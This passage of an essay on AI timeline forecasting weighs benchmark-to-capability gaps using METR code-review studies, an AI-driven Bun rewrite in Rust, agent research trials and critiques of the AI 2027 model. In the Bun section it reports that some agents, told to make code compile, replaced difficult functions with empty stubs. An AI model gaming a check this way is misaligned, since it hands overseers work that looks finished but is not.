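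Jurkovic instead moved his median a year later but brought the end of his interval forward from 2044 to 2040. He must have thought the simulation gave too much weight to both the earliest and latest dates. Allowing for more sources of uncertainty usually widens a range, so his narrower one suggests that he did not entirely trust the simulation's long tail.

Four days after publication, Lifland changed the late end of his range from 2050 to "after 2050". The critic thought even these ranges severely understated the uncertainty. The authors accepted this to some extent and replied that they also had uncertainty from outside the model.

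The corrections show how large that uncertainty was. In April, the simpler model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was about 55%. Fixing the problems that the two critics and the authors had found lowered it to about 30%. The April forecast held up in the sense that its 80% interval easily contained the new median. But a planner who had relied on the 55% would have had to cut it by almost half within eight months, without any news about AI.

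### What a plan can take from an interval of 70 years

Lifland's May interval for the arrival of a superhuman coder runs from February 2026 to 2095. That is too wide to identify a year to prepare for. It is more useful for judging the chance that one arrives during the period a plan covers.

Lifland's example is a person deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. If they think there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive while they are studying and make them regret going, they can weigh that against the other 90% without knowing whether the median is 2029 or 2031. Lifland argued that a person who refuses to use a number still relies on one, because ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away.

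The critic thought people should not base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and should choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agreed with the advice about plans, but thought it hard to apply without numbers. Someone who takes extreme uncertainty to mean that the date is equally likely to fall in any of the next thousand years can ignore the next decade, but someone who takes it to mean giving some weight to what AI companies' own researchers expect cannot.

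The interval does help here, because it is a reason not to be confident in either direction. On Lifland's numbers, it would be a bad bet to rely on a superhuman coder arriving by 2030, or on one not arriving by then. A company could use the forecast to justify preparing its security early, since the preparation would still be useful if the date turned out to be late. The forecast would be a much weaker reason to borrow money that the company could repay only if AI had automated its engineering by 2030.

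Some parts of the forecast are too fragile for any plan to depend on. A difference of a few months between two medians means little when a single bug can shift the result by nine. The probability for one particular year is also unreliable, because small changes in the shape of the distribution can change it a lot. The late end of the interval, 2095, is the least informative figure. It comes from multiplying long tails and assuming that the slowdowns of the late 2020s last for the rest of the century, and no forecaster claimed to know anything about AI research in the 2080s.

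The median also moves later as time passes without a superhuman coder. The May model gave about a 10% chance that one would arrive before February 2026. The forecasters still placed its arrival in the future after that month had passed, so someone using the May figures should remove the runs with earlier dates and spread their probability over the rest. The new median is then the old 55th percentile. Because the distribution has a long tail of late dates, the median moves further than it would in a symmetrical forecast, even if nothing else has changed.

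## How large have such gaps proved when measured?

Since the forecasters estimated the gaps in early 2025, researchers have compared AI's test scores with experts' judgments of the same work and with the software that AI users released. Forecasters can convert some of these results into months of AI progress. Others show a large gap but not how long AI will take to close it.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

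METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study of whether AI's code is good enough to use. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects, one with about 100,000 lines of code and the other with 8 million. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model passed the developers' tests, which were hidden from it, in 38% of attempts. The researchers then read the code from 15 attempts and judged that a project could accept none of it without substantial further work, though four of the attempts had passed every test.

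Apart from code that didn't work, the most common faults were missing tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task. The estimate is rough because it came from METR's staff rather than the projects' developers. It also can't be converted into months of AI progress, since it doesn't measure how soon AI could do the repairs itself.

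The study bears somewhat on the engineering-complexity gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon on METR's usual tasks was about an hour, so a 38% pass rate on tasks of 1.3 hours is roughly what one would expect. Working in a very large codebase didn't seem to make it much harder for the AI to write working code for short tasks. But the codebase also had strict standards for documentation, formatting and tests, which the AI failed to meet.

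METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) made a similar comparison with more tasks and better-placed judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tasks came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The reviewers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written the code. Most of the changes they saw had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted those that had failed as rejected.

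Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

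Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some didn't fix the problem or broke another part of the program. METR doesn't claim the models couldn't do better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. If so, part of this gap could be closed without further AI progress.

The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly than the benchmark's, by 9.6 points a year. If the gap is widening, forecasters can't treat it as a fixed delay. But the estimate is weak. When the comparison includes only models that held the record at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

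### Converting the difference into months

METR also turned both sets of scores into 50% time horizons, which makes this the easiest result to express in months. The last column below gives the number of times the maintainers' horizon must double to reach the tests' horizon:

| Model | Horizon by the benchmark's tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|
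| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.6 |

The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is between ten and eleven months if each doubling takes four months, and a year and a half if each takes seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

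Another way to convert the gap into time is to find when the tests' horizon first reached eight minutes. A straight line between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025) puts that around September 2024, a year before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. Jurkovic used the same kind of calculation to get a lag of 7 to 15 months between clean and messy tasks.

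A gap of about a year would be twice Lifland's estimate for feedback loops and four times Jurkovic's, but shorter than FutureSearch's 18 months. It doesn't correspond exactly to the feedback-loops gap, because the maintainers also judged whether code followed their project's conventions, which belongs partly to specialisation. The tasks were also much smaller. The human-written solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, while the feedback milestone involves more than 20,000.

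The horizons are uncertain, partly because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to find where success falls to 50%. In describing the calculation, METR doesn't mention the adjustment for human-written changes. If the horizons come from the maintainers' raw decisions, some of the gap reflects strict reviewers who would also have rejected a third of the human code. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a large amount, but not that the doubling times differ.

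Another estimate comes from a Redwood Research researcher, who thinks AI's horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this factor isn't growing quickly. That gap equals 1 to 1.6 doublings, or four to six months at the same pace. These tasks are the closest to a superhuman coder's work, so a reliable figure would be very useful, but this one is the researcher's impression rather than a test result.

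His record on a similar ratio is a reason for caution. He had expected the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By early 2026 he thought it was about 20 times as long, and that more than 100 times was plausible. He had underestimated the ratio by 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress, even though he works with these systems every day.

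### Half a million lines in eleven days

The best evidence on engineering complexity comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how AI translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted the change because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Work began on 3 May 2026, and the new version replaced the old one in the project's main codebase eleven days later.

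Judged by size alone, AI has met the engineering-complexity milestone, which requires changing more than 20,000 lines in files that total more than 500,000 lines. The translation added about a million lines, roughly 50 times the minimum, to replace a codebase of about the required size. The AI had clear instructions and tests, which the milestone allows.

But the tests were unusually helpful. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could check the Rust version. The suite makes more than a million checks on Linux, and Sumner confirmed that no tests had been skipped or deleted. The old program also served as an exact specification, which the AI could read whenever it was unclear how a function should behave.

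Claude checked the code before the tests could run. For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two more looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

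Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, tried the method on three files, and then monitored the agents for most of the eleven days. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the procedure instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the codebase undid each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when told to make the code compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Without an engineer who knew Bun well, such problems might have lasted much longer.

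Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation but not after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. His team has fixed them all, and the new version also removes 128 bugs from the last Zig release.

Sumner has an interest in the outcome. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model. But the code is in wide use. Willison (2026) searched the program file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including some of Bun's.

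The translation still falls short of the milestone in other ways. One success under close supervision can't show that AI would succeed 80% of the time on a wide variety of projects. A translation is also easier to divide than most large changes, because each agent can work on one file with the original to refer to. The agents did have to make the files work together later, but they didn't have to make design decisions, as they would if they were changing how a company's training system stores its data.

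The case weakens one of FutureSearch's reasons for expecting a longer gap. Its forecasters thought AI might need new training examples before it could make 20,000-line changes to large codebases. Here, AI made a much larger change, but with an existing program to copy and a lot of checking. AI might still need such examples to make large changes without a program to copy.

Sumner put the project's computing cost before the merge at about $165,000, and thought that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the work. At 2,000 hours a year and the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues used for wages, those engineers would have cost about $864,000, roughly five times as much as the computing.

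The speed came from using many agents at once. If 64 copies ran for all eleven days, they spent about 17,000 hours on work that Sumner thought would take people 6,000. Each copy was then slower than one engineer, at least on this job and with several copies checking each other. Every copy of a superhuman coder must be 30 times as fast as the best engineer. This crude calculation suggests that low cost and many copies don't close the whole cost-and-speed gap.

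No earlier model attempted the same translation under the same conditions, so the project shows that AI could do it by a certain date, but not how fast AI was improving. A forecaster can use it to rule out a very long gap for code size, but not to estimate the gap in months.

### Research questions with no tests

The forecasters disagreed most about work without a clear test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied such work by giving AI agents the central question of an unpublished research paper, so the agents couldn't have seen the answer during training or found it on the web. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then graded the agents' paper as though they were reviewing it for a leading conference.

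There were two such papers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives differs from the data it learned from. Each run gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for the model's own use, and separate credits for running experiments.

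The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't get past was a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

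Both papers scored poorly, receiving a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both graders were confident in their decisions. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the human researchers' early ones, but dropped them after small experiments on invented or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. David Africa, one of the graders, said its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for couldn't work.

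The study tested for more than the feedback milestone requires. A superhuman coder need not choose its own experiments, so an AI could fail at open-ended research and still qualify. But some of the agents' failures were in skills the milestone does require. They ran experiments too small to support their conclusions, finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and didn't backtrack when a plan failed. An engineer asked to make training runs fail less often would need to avoid all these mistakes.

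A lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the agents sent drafts to other AI systems for review, and these pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and gave serious objections about as much attention as small ones. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which is very easy to check. It is unclear how useful the AI reviewers were, since they saw no good papers and might have rejected anything.

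Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool, to see whether the failures came from their choice of model or software. The new agent spent its $3,000 in a little over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It found a real dataset to work with, which the first agent had mostly failed to do, but the other problems were much the same.

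The main weakness is that the sample was only two questions. The graders also had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published most of the raw material so that others could judge it, and the findings about page limits, unspent budgets and tiny experiments don't depend much on anyone's opinion.

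A rejected paper that scored 2 might be half a year from acceptance or ten years, and nobody knows which because no trend has been measured on this scale. Giving a series of models the same kind of question would produce one. In the researchers' own trial runs, the same model wrote worse papers with its extended reasoning switched off. This suggests that the quality of the work responds to changes in the AI, but it is a single comparison between two settings of one model.

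Redwood Research describes a less severe version of the same weakness on smaller projects. The author's system could complete parts of fairly simple AI safety projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. It often made up for poor judgement by being more thorough, which meant doing a lot of low-value work. A superhuman coder could do the same if computing power were cheap, but experiments on large models are expensive, and running too many would use up resources that the company needs elsewhere.

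### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what happens to AI-written code during software development. Their data covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and included records of when each developer first adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because current developers who appeared not to use AI might be using it privately.

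The tools were of three kinds: ones that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task and work on it alone. Using all three multiplied a developer's output by the following amounts:

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
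| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.25. Extra code is therefore a poor substitute for human effort.

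In a simple case with equal weights on the two inputs, which are invented for illustration, the formula is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the code arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If human effort stays the same, output rises by 21% when AI doubles the amount of code, and by only 26% when AI supplies an unlimited amount. Each additional stage that needs human effort reduces the gain further.

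This finding concerns work inside an organisation, for which the 2025 model has no separate gap. It also can't be converted into months, because how far releases lag behind commits would depend on how much code people can review, as well as on what AI can do. A forecaster using Jurkovic's method would put the lag at several years, since all the tools together now raise releases by 30%, less than the 40% by which the autocomplete tools that appeared in 2022 raised commits. But the lag could shrink quickly if AI learned to review code reliably, or stay the same while AI got much better at writing it.

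The result is more relevant to how much AI speeds up research before a superhuman coder exists. Lifland and Jurkovic already allowed for a loss of this kind in their guess for the speed-up at saturation, but they had in mind a bottleneck in computing power, not human review.

The study is limited as evidence about AI companies because it excludes most internal software, which is what their engineers mainly write, and can't measure quality directly. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools and might have done so when they were about to be busier, although the researchers found no sign of different trends beforehand. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of apps in the first three months after release didn't rise in any of them.

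### How far AI is from the 89-hour horizon

The forecasters' central estimate is that the first milestone requires an 80% time horizon of about 89 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. Its author's median forecast for the best model at the end of that year had been 24 hours, and AI reached half of that within a couple of months. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still a fifth of its 50% horizon, the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in 2025, it was about 2.4 hours.

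That is close to the 2.7 hours that the model assumes for an AI that has just saturated RE-Bench. The forecasters' assumption about saturation therefore fits early 2026 fairly well, around when Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench. Lifland's median forecast for saturation was nearly a year later.

AI needs a little over five doublings to get from 2.4 hours to 89 hours. At four months per doubling, this would take until late 2027. Stronger models have come out since Claude Opus 4.6, so AI has probably already closed some of that gap.

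The starting point is uncertain because METR has few very long tasks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the human times for these are more often guesses than measurements. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had already warned that METR's tasks might not measure horizons much beyond eight hours. A set of tasks whose longest took people about 30 hours could not confirm an 80% horizon of 89 hours. A forecaster would need much longer tasks or would have to extend a curve fitted to shorter ones.

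On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI's 50% time horizon may already exceed 89 hours, though the milestone requires 80% success. A Redwood Research author estimated that the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years by March 2026. He also thought that relatively little of AI companies' current research is of this kind, because checking the results usually takes expensive experiments or good judgement.

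In 2025 the same author, at Redwood Research, had a median estimate of about two years from the horizon milestone (80% success on month-long benchmark tasks) to the full automation of research engineering, allowing for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland's medians for the six later gaps add up to 24.5 months before any such speed-up, which would shorten them, so the Redwood estimate is longer. It is also a forecaster's guess rather than a measurement, but its endpoint is similar and it doesn't depend on a list of separate gaps.

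### Did the gaps close in the assumed order?

Each milestone includes the ones before it, so AI can't reach them out of order, but the separate abilities have arrived in a different order.

AI translated half a million lines of code while its measured 80% horizon on varied tasks was probably still a matter of hours. This cost much less than human engineers would have, although the model puts cost and speed near the end of its sequence of gaps. AI's judgement is still weak on work without a clear test. This weakness causes trouble on 17-line changes as well as on week-long research projects, so it appears before AI has mastered long tasks.

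This matters most for Lifland's estimate of the feedback gap. He assumed that AI would close a little over three-quarters of the gap by learning to do massive coding projects. AI has now done some such projects, but agents from the same period still couldn't tell when an experiment was too small to support a conclusion. Different models did the two kinds of work, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that he discounted the gap too much.

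A writer at Redwood Research suggests that judgement might remain behind because it improves mainly through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, except where the model gets intensive practice on tasks. He guesses that progress in pretraining is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If so, a feedback gap that Lifland put at 6 months would take 12 to 18 months to close.

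As a rough exercise, suppose a forecaster makes this change to Lifland's estimates and also assumes that large codebases add no time of their own. Lifland's medians would then add up to between 45 and 52 months, instead of 42.5. Removing the engineering-complexity gap from FutureSearch's estimates and leaving its feedback gap at 18 months would reduce its total from 75 months to 64. The difference between the two totals would fall from 32 months to between 12 and 18. Most of the remaining difference comes from the gaps for cost and speed and for unforeseen difficulties, which these studies do not measure well.

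## Can the gaps be listed in advance and the estimates tested?

So far, researchers have mostly measured gaps that Lifland and Jurkovic had already listed, but a forecast can also be wrong because the list leaves something out. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that such forecasts have a poor record because people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so new gaps turn up when AI closes the listed ones.

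### Do new gaps appear when the old ones close?

Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best human chess players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing but play chess.

Lifland replied that with earlier benchmarks it was generally clearer that solving them would still leave AI far from superhuman coding or AGI, though he accepted chess as a warning. His reply is somewhat persuasive, because RE-Bench, unlike chess, consists of the kind of work the forecast is about. But the distance between chess and general intelligence looks obvious today partly because people have seen a machine win at chess without general intelligence following.

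Sceptics have also made poor forecasts. A participant in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum had bet that no AI would win a gold medal in an international programming contest before 2027, and lost 20 months before the deadline. Another participant thought that sceptics had often been wrong about games and narrow tests, while optimists had been wrong about useful work such as driving cars or replacing people on assembly lines. If that pattern holds here, saturation should come earlier than expected and the gaps should take longer to close. The evidence from 2026 leans that way, since RE-Bench scores have risen faster than Lifland's median implied and his estimate for the feedback gap looks too short.

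*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar point with Hofstadter's law, a half-serious rule that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the rule. One of the scenario's authors thought this was a reasonable criticism to the extent that forecasting AI resembles planning a project. People usually underestimate how long their projects will take.

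Lifland gave the point less weight. Three years earlier, his median date for AGI had been around 2060, and by 2025 it was about 2031. Adding time for unforeseen difficulties back then would have moved him further from his present view. *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* interprets the same history differently. It argues that recent progress has been fast but has also revealed many more of the details that separate AI from the goal. AI has mastered an impressive number of these details, but a great many probably remain. The essay admits to having no real evidence for this beyond the difference between AI's test scores and its usefulness.

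A simple sum shows how much the objection could matter. Suppose that closing one list of gaps always reveals another, which takes a fraction r of the time the last one took. If G is the time for the original list, then:

total time = G × (1 + r + r² + …) = G / (1 − r)

Lifland's allowance for unforeseen gaps is 15% of his other medians, which corresponds to an r of about 0.13, and FutureSearch's 25% corresponds to 0.2. If r were 0.5, the time would double. If r were 1 or more, which is roughly what happened after Deep Blue, the sum would have no limit and the method could not give a date.

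Nobody knows r for RE-Bench. Lifland named four gaps in December 2024 and six in April 2025, and the two additions, parallel projects and specialisation, account for only about three of his 42.5 months. This is weak evidence for a small r, because he had said in December that there were other gaps he considered less important. AI agents have since turned out to be poor at setting priorities, which no named gap clearly covers, and this suggests a larger r. The objection justifies a larger allowance than Lifland's or Jurkovic's, but not abandoning the list.

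### Shortfalls that users notice but can't name

A participant in the December 2024 LessWrong discussion argued that forecasters who use benchmark trends to size the gaps will be too optimistic. AI companies train their models to do well on whatever they can measure, and the gaps are, almost by definition, abilities without a standard score. Progress on them should therefore be slower than progress on benchmarks. A longer list of gaps would not solve this problem.

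The participant's own work was the main evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have beaten them in a coding contest, but it could not do their job for a day, or probably even for an hour, without constant help. They found it hard to say what was missing, but suggested taste, agency, seeing what matters in a messy situation, and asking about unclear instructions instead of guessing.

They also pointed to GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 scored barely above chance on it, and 18 months later the best models outperformed experts. Someone who knew only those scores would greatly overestimate the newer models as research assistants and underestimate GPT-4.

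One reply in the discussion was that companies may be right to leave these weaknesses alone for now. If they have more good ideas than time to test them, faster coding under human supervision is the most useful thing AI can offer, and they can work on taste later, when they are moving faster.

*Updates from Comments* quotes a stronger reply from Lifland. Coding tasks that take a few hours are easy to check, but those that take months have intermediate steps that are hard to check and goals that are often vague, so AI that learns to do them must also learn much of what users find missing. He therefore expected AI to automate coding not long before it automated less tidy work.

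Events since then have weakened this argument. AI has completed very large software projects by writing its own tests, while its judgement on small research projects has stayed poor. It did not learn the missing skills from long tasks as reliably as Lifland expected.

The participant's argument is also too strong in one respect, because shortfalls that are hard to name can still be measured. When METR asked maintainers whether they would accept AI's code, and when Kirgis and colleagues had researchers grade AI's papers, they measured qualities that no automatic test could score. Human judgement is expensive and sometimes inconsistent, so companies may improve these qualities more slowly than test scores, but they can still measure their progress.

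The model accounts for unnamed shortfalls only through the "other" gap. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the unnamed abilities improve. Measuring the gap in 2024-months suits abilities that improve along with everything else, but if the unnamed ones improve a third as fast, Lifland's 5.5 months becomes 16.5. In the simulation, AI help with research also shortens this gap as much as any other, although research should be hardest to speed up where nobody can easily tell whether an experiment worked.

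Lifland's distribution gives the "other" gap a less than 4% chance of taking more than five years at the 2024 pace, and FutureSearch's gives it about 10%. Either distribution is reasonable for someone who thinks the unnamed abilities are improving, but a forecaster who thinks they are hardly improving needs a much longer gap.

### What if AI needs a new paradigm?

The participant who doubted that RE-Bench is very informative about new paradigms also worried that AI might automate research in the wrong order. AI might soon take over the more routine part, such as making programs run faster. If the remaining progress depends on new concepts, and inventing them is the one thing AI can't do until it has them, automating the routine part would not produce them.

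The participant's example was belief propagation, a method Judea Pearl developed in 1982 for calculating probabilities in a network of connected facts. A 1960s mainframe could have run it, so its development did not depend on better computers. A team of tireless research engineers would probably not have developed it any sooner.

But Robert Gallager had published essentially the same method in 1962, as a way of correcting errors in transmitted data. A researcher who recognised the connection in 1996 pointed this out in the discussion and suggested that AI could speed up research just by linking known ideas. Another participant added that Gallager didn't notice how general his method was, and that Pearl restricted his to simple networks where the answer is exact. The breakthrough was to use it as an approximation on all sorts of problems. The case is better evidence for the value of AI that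 reads everything than of AI that can only code, so it supports each side a little.

Kokotajlo was willing to add new paradigms to the list of gaps but thought them a mediocre addition. He doubted that the line between old and new paradigms would hold up under scrutiny, and noted that experts had repeatedly declared some ability out of reach for language models shortly before the models acquired it. His opponents answered that these surprises didn't establish that current methods would be enough within two or three years. They argued that search engines had also given computers a startling new ability, to produce excellent poetry in seconds by finding it, and that this was no reason to expect computers to write poems.

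Lifland agreed that the method would not be very informative if AI needed a paradigm shift before it could substantially speed up research, and if benchmark trends could not be used to predict when that shift would come. But he doubted that AI needs such a shift, and thought that very fast coding would help people find new paradigms. His doubt seems reasonable for the superhuman coder, which need not invent new kinds of AI. The objection is more plausible for forecasts of AGI, or if learning on the job turns out to require a new training method.

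A forecaster's doubt here is a probability that the rest of the model doesn't apply, so adding a few months to the forecast can't express it. Suppose they think there is a 25% chance that AI needs a new paradigm that will take decades to arrive. The median of their combined forecast is then the model's 67th percentile, which is years later than its 50th in a distribution with a tail as long as Lifland's.

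### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing. If a fraction p of some work goes s times as fast and the rest goes at its old pace, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Even if s is infinite, the result cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p). If AI did 90% of AI research instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this mainly to the part of the scenario that follows the superhuman coder. The forecasters estimated that people working without AI tools or extra computing power would need 3.4, 19 and 95 years for the three stages from there to superintelligence. In the scenario, the stages take much less time because AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 at the start and by 2,000 at the end. If even one part in 2,000 of the work stayed at human speed, the multiplier could not reach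 2,000. The essay suggests many kinds of work that might stay at that speed, including collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety.

The forecasters had partly answered this in advance by arguing that AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress without speeding up coding. The essay's author replied that this holds if progress is the product of two factors, but that research involves many activities, and AI would probably be late to learn how to choose good experiments.

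The author later withdrew the main objection after Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, cleared up a misunderstanding by explaining that each milestone refers to AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman coder has to beat every research engineer at every engineering task, so no slow part of engineering is left once AI reaches that milestone. The author accepted this but thought reaching the milestones might take longer than they had assumed. For a benchmarks-and-gaps model, the objection then becomes the one about completeness, because its list of gaps must include whichever ability AI gains last.

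The withdrawal leaves the question open for the years before the superhuman coder, when AI still lacks some of the listed abilities. The simulation assumes that AI is already speeding up research in those years. Halfway across the gaps, the intended formula makes algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast as it would be without AI. By Amdahl's law, that speedup requires AI to do at least 47% of the work, even if it does its share instantly.

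Lifland's final multiplier of 8.5 requires automating 88% of the work, and Jurkovic's 5.5 requires 82%. Choosing experiments and waiting for them to run would have to fit into the remainder. These shares are easier to reach than they seem, because researchers would change what they work on if engineering took little time, and both forecasters expected the first superhuman coder to also have some research taste. But the unautomated steps can matter a great deal. Demirer and colleagues found that tools that multiplied developers' code output by 17 raised releases by only 30%.

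Another participant defended large speed-ups by imagining the reverse, a company with OpenAI's computing power but 300 mediocre researchers who think and type at a hundredth of normal speed. It would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, so better and faster researchers should cause a big speed-up. The essay's author found this helpful but still worried about activities other than thinking, coding and analysing data. Neither could say how much of AI research those activities make up.

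### Judgement and free parameters

The gaps concern AI systems that do not exist yet. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal calls the estimates guesses that nobody has a good way to validate. He also thinks modelers need to justify the complications in their models, because otherwise they can covertly build in the answer they want.

To show how easily this can happen, he fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's time-horizon data, which then had 11 points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a few months. By his count, the simpler AI 2027 model has about nine parameters and the benchmarks-and-gaps model has about five more. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

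Some of the numbers were also based on weak arguments. The forecasters expected time horizons to grow faster and faster partly because companies had shortened the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. titotal pointed out that this implies slower growth, because older models waited longer for release, so the time between finishing old and new models was longer than the release dates suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to remove the argument.

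A LessWrong commenter concluded that the technical details were free parameters that the forecasters had tuned to support their intuitions. The commenter thought that someone who chooses the inputs that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose their gap sizes mostly by judgement and did not fit them to the 11 data points, so the problem isn't overfitting. Because the estimates never depended on time-horizon data, new data of that kind can't correct them.

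Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the numbers to his beliefs to some extent without meaning to, and that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast. But the modelling also moved his own dates, first earlier and then later, and Kokotajlo changed his median to 2028 in significant part because of the model. This is some evidence that the forecast did more than reproduce what they already thought.

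The forecasters' main defence was that every forecast of AGI relies on judgement, and that theirs was the "least bad" model available. They said they would welcome more validation but couldn't get it without leaving out factors that matter a lot. Publishing the model showed their reasoning and let other people correct it. They paid titotal $500 for the mistakes he had found.

The size of the later corrections supports the case for publishing, though nearly all of them concerned code, structure and arithmetic. Critics can find bugs by reading code, but they can't find the true size of the feedback gap that way. Several commenters also pointed out that the best available model may not be good enough to use. One recalled the economist Paul Samuelson, whose predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's came with a formal model and were badly wrong.

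Other readers disagreed about what the exchange had shown. The economist Tyler Cowen took it as support for his view that warnings about AI need peer review and formal modelling. A LessWrong writer who went through the critique point by point replied that a detailed public critique was a good example of peer review. He thought titotal was holding a forecast about people and companies to the standards of physics, and that the criticisms affected the dates but not the main conclusions. Yet he agreed that the gap estimates were mostly guesses, and said he would probably use them to inform his intuition but leave them out of the final calculation.

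Another LessWrong participant had always read the forecast as a check that the scenario didn't contradict existing trends. titotal's six curves suggest that this check is easy to pass, because a forecaster who can choose among so many curves will nearly always find one that fits both the data and the scenario.

Part of the dispute was about presentation. Lifland accepted that the write-up didn't say prominently how much it relied on intuitive estimates. He had thought that reliance was obvious, and that showing three forecasters' results side by side made it clearer. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer because it might lead readers new to such forecasts to dismiss a model he considered quite informative. In December 2025, he and Jurkovic added notes admitting specific mistakes, including the one in the cost-and-speed gap.

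### What would test the estimates?

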